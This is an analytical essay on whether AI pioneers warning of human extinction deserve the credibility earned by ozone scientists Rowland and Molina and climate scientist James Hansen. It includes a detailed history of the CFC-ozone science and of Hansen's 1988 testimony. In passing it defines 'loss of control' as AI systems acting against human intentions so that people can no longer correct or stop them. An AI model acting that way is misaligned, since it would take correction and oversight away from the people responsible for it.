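# Atmospheric scientists and AI pioneers as public witnesses to catastrophe: does the credibility carry over?

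## The comparison and the people in it

Since 2023, several of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that the technology they helped create could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. People who want governments to heed them sometimes compare them to the atmospheric scientists who gave earlier warnings. In the 1970s, two chemists warned that gases from spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and in the 1980s, climate scientists told the United States Congress that the planet was warming. Both warnings proved largely correct. People who make the comparison suggest that the AI researchers deserve some of the credibility the atmospheric scientists earned.

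All of these people acted as *witnesses*, researchers who publicly tell legislators or citizens that a technology or product threatens serious harm. *Credibility transfer* means believing one group of witnesses more because another, similar-seeming group turned out to be right. Whether that is reasonable depends heavily on how similar the groups are, so it matters who the people were and what exactly their admirers and critics have compared.

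### The witnesses

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina were chemists at the University of California, Irvine. In 1974 they argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable industrial gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. They based this on a calculation, as no damage had yet been observed. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole eleven years later.

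James Hansen, a NASA scientist, is probably the best remembered of the climate researchers who addressed Congress. On June 23, 1988, he told a Senate committee that the greenhouse effect had already arrived. This was *formal testimony*, a statement to a legislative committee. Philosophers use "testimony" much more broadly, for anything one person believes on another's word, so a newspaper interview or a social media post also counts.

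Geoffrey Hinton has the highest standing among the AI researchers. He won a Nobel Prize for his work in the field and left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, as the science writer Philip Ball recounts in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. According to Fortune, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, launched the nonprofit LawZero with $30 million to build AI that does not act on its own and can help check large companies' systems.

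The former company staff are a more mixed group. Jan Leike left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2024, complaining that safety had fallen behind product launches. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that his post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads a safety research team there, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Such estimates of *extinction risk* are usually personal judgements.

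A witness may report a finding, explain a risk or press for a particular policy, which is *advocacy*. Hansen was reporting a finding when he told senators that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Hinton and Bengio were advocating when they signed an open letter in October 2026. It called for specific precautions, including that AI models able to carry out cyberattacks be kept on machines with no internet connection, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*. A witness with a good record at one of these does not necessarily have a good record at another.

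### What people have compared

Direct comparisons of the witnesses are surprisingly scarce, and two of the plainest come from internet forums. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, equated Hansen's 1988 testimony with some of the Senate hearings on AI held the year before the comment. The surrounding discussion describes scientific consensus as something people build, partly by acting as though the issue matters and partly by countering industry's attempts to obscure it. On that view, Hansen's testimony was an early step towards agreement, and nobody should demand that AI researchers agree before they speak.

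On a related forum, another commenter was choosier about the period. The right counterpart of today's AI safety researchers, in this account, is the climate scientist of the 1970s and 1980s. Those scientists were not experts in batteries or steelmaking, and it would have made no sense to expect a plan for replacing fossil fuels from them, so the lack of a ready fix for AI should surprise nobody. This does compare people, but it excuses a missing remedy and gives no reason to think the diagnosis correct. It also concedes quite a lot, since the commenter has the early climate scientists working before computer models and ice cores. (That overstates the gap. Climate modellers had published computer projections of warming from carbon dioxide since the 1960s.)

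After Coxon's resignation, the comparison appeared in opinion journalism. *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide*, a column in Common Dreams, goes through the ways humanity could destroy itself. It presents Hansen's testimony as the moment when people learned about warming and Hubinger's estimate as the news about AI. Most of the column is about the threats, and where it does compare people, they are physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard, who worked on the atomic bomb and then campaigned for limits on it. These physicists arguably resemble Hinton more than Rowland or Hansen do, because they had helped to make the thing they warned about.

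Other writers compare people who doubt AI risk with those who deny climate change. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) adapted a definition of climate change denial to define "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He warned that such denial could hold back safeguards just as climate denial had delayed action by governments. The definition assumes a consensus, which he finds in "the AI Safety community, and beyond it", citing open letters as evidence. But people tend to enter that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement gives an outsider less evidence than it otherwise might. Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence about future, superintelligent systems is weaker and that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about them. He also cites a 2009 panel of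 AI experts who were sceptical overall about large-scale *loss of control*, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. By September 2026 the label had appeared in a headline in The Nation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

Most people who mention climate and AI together, however, are comparing the problems. In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman argues that both produce many harms through a single channel (greenhouse gases in one case, growing AI capability in the other) and that both need government action, up to and including treaties. He advises patiently building organisations, shifting opinion and collecting small victories. He also lists differences, one of which matters for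 any comparison of witnesses: people can measure global warming objectively, but not AI capabilities, still less AI risks. Hinton appears only as an example of another difference. Newman writes that for much of the climate movement's history few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the problem, whereas many AI practitioners do, and some prominent ones have left their companies over it.

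Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, likewise compares only the problems and the activists, noting that both debates revolve around a point of no return and both have their "doomers". The host of The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, likened a warning from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to those about nuclear war and runaway heating. Hinton also compared threats in 2023, when he called the danger from AI "more urgent" than climate change, according to the New York Post (2024). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by AI experts, compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention climate or ozone.

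Comparisons of policy are the most hopeful in tone. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), an episode of the Center for Humane Technology's podcast Your Undivided Attention, features Susan Solomon, who went to Antarctica in the 1980s to find out why the ozone hole had formed. The hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, raise the idea of a Montreal Protocol for AI, after the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs. (According to the Center's summary, every nation gathered in Montreal that year, but Solomon recalls about 25 countries at first.) Solomon, herself an atmospheric scientist, was cautious about the comparison. She said that she was no AI expert but saw what might be a big difference. American shoppers had turned away from spray cans before anyone discovered the hole, she said, and the chemical companies could see a way to gain from other products, while AI companies are thinking about the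 enormous sums they could make. Her remarks concern public demand and profit, not the reliability of AI researchers.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, had already given its 2021 award to Solomon, Stephen Andersen and Joseph Farman for their work on the ozone hole. In September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* drew its precedents from nuclear weapons and infectious disease, which governments have managed before. A treaty that worked is a reason to think that nations can cooperate once they accept a danger, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

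### Three claims the comparison can carry

Someone who compares Hinton to Rowland may be making any of three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The claim from track record is that the atmospheric scientists were right, so the AI researchers may be right too. Only this claim involves credibility transfer in the strict sense. It has an obvious selection problem, because people remember Rowland, Molina and Hansen partly for having been right. A fair test needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate a rate for a new one, that includes scientists whose alarms came to nothing. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the columnist assembles a rival class from memory (nuclear war, nuclear winter, climate change) and observes that the apocalypse never arrived. This list needs as much scrutiny as the list of scientists who were right. Nuclear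 winter was a forecast of what would follow a nuclear war, and there has been no such war. The columnist also doesn't name a climate scientist who predicted human extinction within ten or twenty years. A reader who commented on Newman's essay made a similar case from failed climate predictions, but cited Al Gore and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who are politicians.

Track record also matters less if the AI warnings were reached differently from the earlier ones. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the RAND Corporation, calls forecasts of AI extinction "prophecies" because they all rest on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be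 one that people can prove or disprove. Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, yet he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported. Ball (2026) maintains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. A list of AI researchers' predictions that were specific enough to fail, with dates and outcomes, would show whether he is right.

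The more modest claim from hostility is that attacks on AI researchers prove little, because critics attacked the atmospheric scientists too. Yampolskiy collected dozens of insults, among them "luddite", "technopanic" and "pseudoscientific", and the columnist in Common Dreams objects to "chicken-little" dismissals. Even if the claim is sound, it only removes a reason for doubt. Finding out how much an attack reveals would require counting attacks on scientists who proved wrong as well as on those who proved right. If critics attacked nine in ten of both groups, hearing of an attack should not change our beliefs. If they attacked mistaken scientists more often than correct ones, an attack would be some evidence that a scientist was wrong.

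It also matters what the critics allege, because "Luddite" is an insult, while the suspicion that a warning doubles as advertising is a factual allegation. Coxon evidently expected that suspicion, since he wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". Critics can have their own interests too. A Washington Post editorial urged scepticism about the warnings, and The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI laboratory in 2025.

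The argument from inside knowledge is that these people understand the technology and speak against their own interest. The campaign group Public Citizen wrote, "Believe the researchers and whistleblowers". Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* includes a remark by Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, though this rests on his own impression. The argument does not depend on the comparison with atmospheric scientists, who were not industry insiders. Rowland and Molina worked at a university and Hansen for the government. A closer match for Coxon would be a chemist who resigned from a CFC manufacturer and denounced its product.

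People who know how to build a system may not know what it will do to the world. The Washington Post's editorial writers denied that AI developers have "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist. Yampolskiy observes that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to place emergency exits. He was writing about sceptics among AI researchers, but the point applies equally to Hinton and Bengio, who made their names in neural networks, not safety research. The columnist in The American Conservative is unimpressed by the record of past alarms but still gives weight to expertise, arguing that too many better-informed people are worried for the worry to mean nothing. A useful test would compare insiders' forecasts with outsiders' on questions that have since been settled.

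Whether witnesses speak against their own interest is a separate question. The answer depends on their *stake*, meaning the money, employment, reputation or power they gain or lose by giving the warning. In a June 2024 open letter, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). If so, an employee who demands oversight is taking a risk. But Ball argues in Prospect that those who boast about AI and those who dread it both proclaim its awesome power, which suits the industry. Individual cases vary widely. Hinton gave up his post at Google, Hubinger remains at the company whose work he fears, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave his warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor.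 Assessing a witness's stake requires evidence such as salaries, shareholdings, funding and later jobs, which has to be collected person by person.

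## Rowland and Molina, from calculation to confirmation

Sherwood Rowland left an unusually full record of his grants, career and the reasoning behind his warning. It shows fairly exactly what he and Mario Molina knew when they began to speak out in 1974, what they had only calculated, and which of their claims held up.

### The argument of 1974

The argument started from measurements by James Lovelock, a British researcher who had built a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in ordinary air. He found CCl₃F, one of the two main CFCs, near his home in western Ireland, and in 1971 he found it in every sample he tested on a voyage from England to Antarctica. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalled that the amount in the atmosphere was roughly equal to all the CCl₃F that industry had ever made, so hardly any of it seemed to be disappearing.

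Rowland heard these results at a meeting in Florida in January 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had funded his work on radioactive tracers since 1956, let him investigate provided he took some of the money from his existing studies. Molina joined him as a postdoctoral researcher in 1973 and chose the CFC problem from several options. Neither man had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

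Rowland and Molina began by looking for a *sink*, a process that removes a gas from the air. Three sinks remove most gases near the ground. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and hydroxyl (a reactive fragment made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom) attacks almost anything with a carbon–hydrogen bond. The two main CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen. Chemists had established all of this in the laboratory. Rowland and Molina inferred that there was no other sink, but they could only rule out processes they had thought of. Lovelock's totals showed that the gases lasted more than a decade, but not that they would last a century.

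If nothing destroys CFCs near the ground, they drift upwards. Laboratory studies had shown that CCl₃F absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometres. Oxygen and ozone block that light before it reaches the lower atmosphere, so a CFC molecule stays intact until it rises to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There the light breaks it apart and releases a chlorine atom. In 1974 this part of the argument was a calculation, and nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 15 and 50 kilometres up. Rowland and Molina represented all the vertical mixing of the air by a single number, tried several values for it, and calculated that CCl₃F should last 40 to 55 years on average, and CCl₂F₂, the other main CFC, 75 to 150 years.

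The chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide passes that atom to a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2 O₂, which destroys the ozone and leaves the chlorine free to react again. Michael Clyne and his students in London had already measured the rates of these reactions, according to *F. Sherwood Rowland*, a National Academy of Sciences memoir by Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022).

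Chlorine can also react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but at 30 kilometres chlorine is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, wrote that one chlorine atom destroys about 1,000 ozone molecules before it forms hydrogen chloride. Rowland's figure was about 100,000 molecules per chlorine atom. It presumably includes ozone destroyed after hydroxyl splits the hydrogen chloride and releases the chlorine again.

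Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the same cycle several months earlier while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, but they had not connected it with CFCs. Two pairs of researchers had reached the same chemistry from different starting points, which was a good reason to trust it. The reaction rates came from measurements, but the loss of ozone in the real atmosphere was still only a calculation.

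The long lifetimes made the problem serious. If industry releases E tonnes a year and a molecule survives for T years on average, air holding B tonnes (the *burden*) loses B/T tonnes a year. The burden stops growing when losses match emissions, so it approaches E × T. With emissions of 0.5 million tonnes a year and a lifetime of 100 years, that limit is 50 million tonnes.

Those are realistic figures for CCl₂F₂ in the early 1970s. The air then held about five years' production, or 2.5 million tonnes, so keeping emissions constant would eventually have multiplied the burden by 20. The rise would have been slow, since a burden starting from clean air reaches only 63 percent of its final level in the first century. The decline would have been slow too. Even if emissions were cut to zero, half of the gas would remain 69 years later. Waiting for visible damage before acting would therefore have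 committed the world to a good deal more damage.

### From a journal to the Senate

Rowland and Molina were not looking for an environmental problem, and at first they suspected a huge error in their calculations. *Ozone Warning*, a long 1988 profile in the Los Angeles Times, recounts that Rowland's wife asked him one night in late 1973 how the work was going. He said it was going very well, but "It just means, I think, the end of the world." He was more careful in public. *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (Rowland and Molina, 2001) explains that they wanted a paper in a recognised journal before they talked to newspapers, because nobody would believe the story otherwise. Nature published the paper in June 1974, and very little happened. Molina later thought this unsurprising, because the subject was an invisible gas rising towards an invisible layer that blocks invisible rays.

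The reaction came in September, at the American Chemical Society's meeting in Atlantic City, where Rowland warned at a press conference that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. He and Molina also said that people should stop releasing CFCs into the air, which took them from reporting a finding to advocacy. The CFCs made that year were worth about $2 billion, and the industry valued the business that depended on them at $200 billion. Molina said openly that they courted the press because he saw it as the way to get government's attention.

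A House subcommittee heard testimony on 11 and 12 December 1974, and legislators in New York, Oregon and California also took up the question. In June 1975, Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in spray cans, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. The House Subcommittee on Environment and Atmosphere's *Inadvertent modification of upper atmosphere* (1975) records further hearings between 20 May and 31 July of that year.

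Senators Dale Bumpers and Pete Domenici then held nine hearings in 1975 and 1976. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (1975) begins with testimony from 8 to 17 September 1975, and its second part covers 18, 19 and 23 September. The committee's *Stratospheric ozone research and effects* (1976) runs to 580 pages and covers two more days, 25 February and 1 March 1976. By then the senators were asking about much more than chlorine, and witnesses discussed how thinner ozone would affect weather, climate and living things, and what NASA planned to study next.

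For about two years, Rowland recalled, he, Molina and Cicerone were the ones who testified to Congress and state legislatures. Meanwhile, others were checking the science. In June 1975 a federal task force concluded that CFCs were a legitimate cause for concern. It recommended restrictions, which could start by January 1978, unless the National Academy of Sciences found a reason to think otherwise. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down environmentalists who wanted it to act at once, because it saw too little evidence. In September 1976 the Academy endorsed the hypothesis but advised the government to put off regulating. Rowland felt some relief that somebody else had now said, as he put it, that "if they are kooks they're hiding it well."

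In October 1976 two federal agencies proposed to phase CFCs out of spray cans, and in 1978 they banned nearly all such uses. This complicates the lesson Brooks (2012) drew from the affair in *Sherwood Rowland*, that science is not enough and only a disaster spurs action. It took the Antarctic ozone hole to produce a treaty, but the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway all restricted spray cans in the 1970s, before anyone had detected any loss of ozone from CFCs.

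### What the warning cost

A ban offered Rowland little obvious benefit. He had been a professor at Irvine since 1964, and the federal government funded his research. A hostile observer could have pointed out that alarm attracts grants. Washington spent $14.2 million on stratospheric research related to the CFC question in the 1975 budget year, and the Atomic Energy Commission's successor continued to support Rowland and Molina. In 1987 a critic in the Atlantic Monthly did accuse ozone researchers of losing their objectivity to "political and funding pressures." The manufacturers also funded research, spending a little over $1 million by the end of 1975, and they had far more at stake in the answer.

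The harm to Rowland is easier to document. According to Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues, invitations to give seminars dried up for almost a decade, and few students or postdoctoral researchers applied to work with him. Organizers of professional meetings sometimes invited him to speak on CFCs, then quietly withdrew the invitation. Industry officials followed him to colleges and press conferences, where some peppered him with hostile questions. Bumpers remembered personal attacks at some of the Senate hearings, where the industry tried to make Rowland look like an "oddball".

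Some in the aerosol industry also linked criticism of CFCs to the KGB, though accounts differ. The Los Angeles Times reported that in August 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that Soviet intelligence was orchestrating the criticism. According to *How UCI saved the ozone layer* (Wilson and Vasich, 2023), the trade journal Aerosol Age speculated that Rowland himself worked for the KGB.

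Some of this comes from admirers. Blake was Rowland's doctoral student, and Wilson and Vasich wrote for his university's news service. But a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency independently described pressure to keep Rowland out of meetings, or at least to invite an industry scientist to counter him. Such pressure could look mild from outside. In March 1988 a public television programme invited Rowland to discuss ozone alongside an environmentalist and someone from Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer. Du Pont's public affairs manager complained that the panel would pit environmentalists against business and suggested replacing one of the other two guests with a "true, objective scientist". The reporter replaced Rowland with Robert Watson, who had just chaired an ozone panel on which Rowland had served.

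Although Rowland lost company and influence for a time, his career survived comfortably. The National Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 1978, he won several national prizes, and in 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal grants and presenting at least ten papers a year. Molina was more exposed in 1974 because he was a postdoctoral researcher with no permanent job, but Rowland soon became the main spokesman and drew most of the criticism.

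### Did advocacy colour his judgement?

Some of the objections to Rowland were more than insults. Kevin Fay, who ran a lobby for CFC manufacturers and users, asked, "When you have been an advocate, does that color your scientific judgment?" He said that scientists guard their perceived neutrality above everything, and that Rowland's outspokenness had affected how people saw him. Lovelock, whose measurements had started the inquiry, also disliked the campaign. He called for "a bit of British caution" in place of Rowland and Molina's missionary zeal.

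Rowland replied that he had simply done his duty as a citizen, and said that one realises fairly quickly that "no one else is going to" speak. Molina gave the same reason for their decision to go beyond publishing. In 1997 Rowland told a White House meeting that scientists who find something that can harm the environment have a responsibility to see that action follows. This is a decent explanation of why he spoke, but it does not really address Fay's worry, since a person can have a duty to speak and still become a worse judge of the evidence by doing so.

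Rowland's conduct is more informative than his reply. In 1975 there is something for Fay to work with. Chemists had revised several reaction rates since the first predictions. One revision made the expected loss about 1.4 times worse and two others together roughly halved it, according to Lubkin. On those figures alone, the estimate should have come down by about 30 percent. Rowland argued that the net effect was to leave the predictions essentially unchanged, and stood by an eventual loss of 7 to 13 percent if emissions stayed at their 1972 rate. (There were smaller revisions as well, and the range was wide enough to absorb a good deal.)

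In 1976 Rowland and Molina announced a finding that lowered the expected damage to ozone. They had assumed that chlorine nitrate, a compound that forms when chlorine monoxide meets nitrogen dioxide, would be too scarce in the stratosphere to matter. When they made some in the laboratory, they found that it could last long enough to be important, and chlorine bound in chlorine nitrate does not attack ozone. The National Academy of Sciences was about to publish its report and had to hold it back for about six months.

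Brooks criticizes this severely. He writes that after the industry's defenders raised the possibility, Rowland announced that his estimates had been 20 to 30 percent too high before he had checked the work or let others review it. Two months later Rowland found a mistake in his calculations, but by then the Observer had declared that the aerosol scare might be over. When the Academy reported, the New York Times said it recommended a curb on aerosols, while the Washington Post said it opposed a ban.

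The criticism of Rowland's haste seems fair, but the episode is evidence against bias. He was the best-known advocate of a ban, and he publicly weakened his own case when silence would have helped it most. Fay also made a claim about how audiences see scientists who campaign, which researchers have since tested by experiment. But the record gives Fay only modest support on the narrower question of Rowland's judgement.

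### Estimates that would not settle

The first confirmation came in 1975, when two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found that the concentration of CCl₃F fell with height almost exactly as Rowland and Molina had calculated the year before. The gas was reaching the stratosphere, and ultraviolet light was breaking it up. By October at least five groups had run their own full calculations of how CFCs would affect ozone, and despite their different assumptions the results agreed to within about a factor of two.

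Du Pont had meanwhile promised, in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement, to stop making chlorofluorocarbons if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The company also said that no experimental evidence showed any depletion. This was true, and the lack of evidence remained awkward for years, because natural ozone levels vary with the seasons, the weather and the solar cycle, which makes a small downward trend hard to detect.

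In the absence of an observed loss, governments relied on estimates of the loss to come. The National Academy's changed every few years:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone if emissions continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 percent |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

The 1979 panel expected half of the loss within 30 years. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that a British government study had concluded that scientists understood the subject too poorly for such figures to mean much. The British seem to have been right to doubt the precision of the figures. The Academy's highest estimate was at least four times its lowest, and much of the change between estimates came from better measurements of reaction rates and more complicated models. By the early 1980s modellers were including the growth of carbon dioxide and methane,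 and some of their results showed ozone *increasing* in the lower atmosphere. The word "reductions" in the title of the 1982 report was replaced by "changes" in the title of the 1984 report.

An official reading the 1984 report might reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking, but that same year Rowland had reason to fear it was growing. He and Haruo Sato had found that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the inactive forms in which the stratosphere stores most of its chlorine, could react in under a second and release active chlorine. When colleagues added this reaction to a model, the predicted eventual ozone loss rose from 4 percent to 32 percent. There was no evidence yet that the reaction took place in the atmosphere.

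### The hole that nobody predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley Bay. In the 1960s the average October reading had been 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. By 1984 it was below 200. Farman had at first doubted his instruments, partly because a NASA satellite had shown nothing odd. But the satellite's software had been flagging the low readings as possible errors, and when NASA's scientists rechecked them, they found that the loss covered an area larger than the United States.

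Rowland called the Antarctic ozone hole the greatest surprise in the whole story. The 1974 argument implied that ozone would thin slowly worldwide, most strongly near 40 kilometres. Farman had found a rapid loss over Antarctica in spring, and most of it was in the lower stratosphere. The original cycle could not explain this because its second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height near the pole.

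The explanation turned out to involve clouds. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds traps the air over the pole in darkness, and the temperature in the stratosphere drops to about –80°C, cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with each other, as they had in Sato's experiment, and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms. These attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide, and there is now so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules react with one another:

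ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Each chlorine atom can then destroy another ozone molecule. The full cycle is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂ and requires no free oxygen atoms. The nitrogen dioxide that would normally bind the chlorine again is mostly missing, because the clouds have taken up the nitrogen. In 1974, Rowland and Molina had considered only reactions between gases, but they had acknowledged that essentially nothing was known about chlorine's reactions on particles.

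At first, some meteorologists thought that changes in the winds, rather than CFCs, explained the ozone loss over Antarctica, and others proposed natural changes in nitrogen chemistry. In June 1986 a representative of the CFC manufacturers told a Senate hearing that further regulation was not justified. Expeditions over the next two years confirmed that CFCs were the cause. In 1986 Susan Solomon's team in Antarctica detected high levels of chlorine monoxide at the altitudes where ozone was disappearing.

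In 1987 pilots flew single-engine aircraft from southern Chile into the polar air. On 23 August they found abundant chlorine monoxide and nearly normal ozone, as expected when sunlight had only just returned after the polar winter. By 16 September about two-thirds of the ozone inside the ring of winds around the pole was gone. At the edge of the ring, wherever chlorine monoxide rose, ozone fell. This was about as direct as evidence of a cause gets in atmospheric science, and it persuaded almost everyone in the field. Diplomats had agreed the Montreal Protocol that month, before the results were released.

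### The report of March 1988

Until then nobody had shown an ozone loss over heavily populated areas. Statisticians had looked for 11 years and reported none, but they had assumed that any decline would be the same all year round. Rowland and a graduate student, Neil Harris, instead analyzed each calendar month separately in the records from Arosa, a Swiss station that had measured ozone since 1931. They found that several autumn and winter months had less ozone after 1970 than before.

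A large international panel organised by NASA then applied the method more widely. It compared 1965–1975 with 1976–1986, two spans of 11 years, so that the solar cycle would affect both about equally. All 18 northern stations with long enough records showed less winter ozone in the second period. On 15 March 1988 the panel announced that ozone over the United States had fallen since 1969 by 2.3 percent on average and by up to 6.2 percent in winter. Ten days later, nearly 13 years after its advertisement, Du Pont promised to phase out CFCs.

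Rowland chaired the panel's work on these trends, so this was not a wholly independent check on him, but other people made the measurements and well over a hundred scientists took part. Industry accepted the result. At a 1995 House hearing, called largely to air doubts about ozone depletion, Fay testified that the scientific basis for ending CFC production was credible. By then his members had substitutes to sell, which probably made the admission easier. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, has published the exchange.

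### In what sense they were right

Rowland and Molina were right about the mechanism, and their reasoning held up, since nearly every step later passed its own test. By 1995, scientists had compared the CFCs released with the CFCs still in the air and measured lifetimes of 50 years for CCl₃F and 102 for CCl₂F₂, both within the ranges calculated 20 years earlier. The measurements also ruled out a large undiscovered sink, which would have shortened the lifetimes. Ozone declined near 40 kilometres, where Rowland and Molina had said it would. Thinner ozone also let through more ultraviolet light. On one day in October 1993, an Antarctic station recorded a level 25 percent above San Diego's highest that year.

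They were much less accurate about where, when and how severely ozone would be depleted. The worst loss occurred in a place they had not singled out, through reactions they had not included, and decades earlier than they had predicted. The health effects were even less certain. In the 1970s, one Academy estimate was that a 5 percent loss of ozone would cause 8,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. By 1982, the Academy expected at least 12,000 from a 1 percent loss, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

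The forecast that made the headlines, the loss of a tenth of the ozone layer within 50 years, is the hardest to assess. Losses over the northern temperate zone were approaching 10 percent in winter and spring by 1995, but the similarity to the forecast is partly a coincidence, because a volcanic eruption in 1991 had filled the stratosphere with particles on which chlorine could react. The forecast also assumed that people would keep releasing CFCs, which governments prevented.

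## Hansen and the climate scientists who testified

In 1974 Rowland and Molina warned of ozone loss that nobody had yet measured. James Hansen went further in 1988, saying that global warming had already begun and was visible in thermometer readings. Other climate scientists could check that claim immediately, and many thought he had overreached.

### What he told the senators

Hansen (1988) began his testimony on 23 June by saying that the Earth was warmer than at any time in about 100 years of instrumental measurements, and that the four warmest years had all come in the 1980s (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, the hearing record). He expected 1988 to set another record, "barring a remarkable and improbable cooling". It did, and the record lasted only until 1990, according to Columbia Climate School's *James Hansen's Climate Warning, 30 Years Later* (2018).

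Hansen then attributed the warming to greenhouse gases with "a high degree of confidence". To justify this, he had to show that the warming exceeded natural fluctuations and that its size and pattern fitted the greenhouse mechanism. The planet was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average, roughly what his climate model produced. The stratosphere also seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed, which suggests greenhouse gases because a brighter sun would tend to warm both. He admitted that this pattern was "at best just beginning to emerge" and that some of its details did not fit.

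Finally, Hansen said the warming was large enough to change the odds of extreme weather. He defined a hot summer as one that would have ranked in the warmest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in that period was 33 percent. In his model, the chance in Washington rose to between 55 and 70 percent by the 1990s.

One of Hansen's remarks went beyond what his model could support. During a severe Midwestern drought, he said the model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and Southeast, apparently because the Atlantic warmed more slowly than the land. He added that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. In *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, Hansen (2021) calls the remark about extra heat a mistake, since the model did not simulate changes in ocean circulation. Later models that did simulate them showed the water off the East Coast warming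 more than average.

### What the 99 percent referred to

Hansen told the senators that a warming of 0.4°C had about a 1 percent probability of happening by chance, so he was 99 percent confident that it was "a real warming trend". This famous figure applied to a narrower claim than most people remember, because he gave no number for his confidence that greenhouse gases had caused the warming.

Hansen's calculation used the standard deviation of global temperature around its 30-year average, which is about 0.13°C. A warming of 0.4°C is three times that. If each year's temperature were an independent draw from a bell curve, a year that warm would occur about once in 740 years. But years are not independent, because a warm ocean stays warm for some time, and a single century of readings contains few examples of slow natural swings. Hansen's figure of 1 percent made some allowance for this,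 but he could not have known the chance very precisely.

Reporters soon mistakenly applied Hansen's 99 percent figure to the cause of the warming. A 1988 news story in the Press Herald said that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Craig (2008), in *Hansen to Congress*, reported that he was 99 percent certain that pollution was warming the Earth and "causing droughts and heat waves". Even Gavin Schmidt (2018), a climate scientist who admires Hansen, wrote in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* that Hansen was 99 percent sure people were already seeing the effects of human-caused warming. An editor's note to Revkin (2008), in *Endless Summer*, reports the figure correctly.

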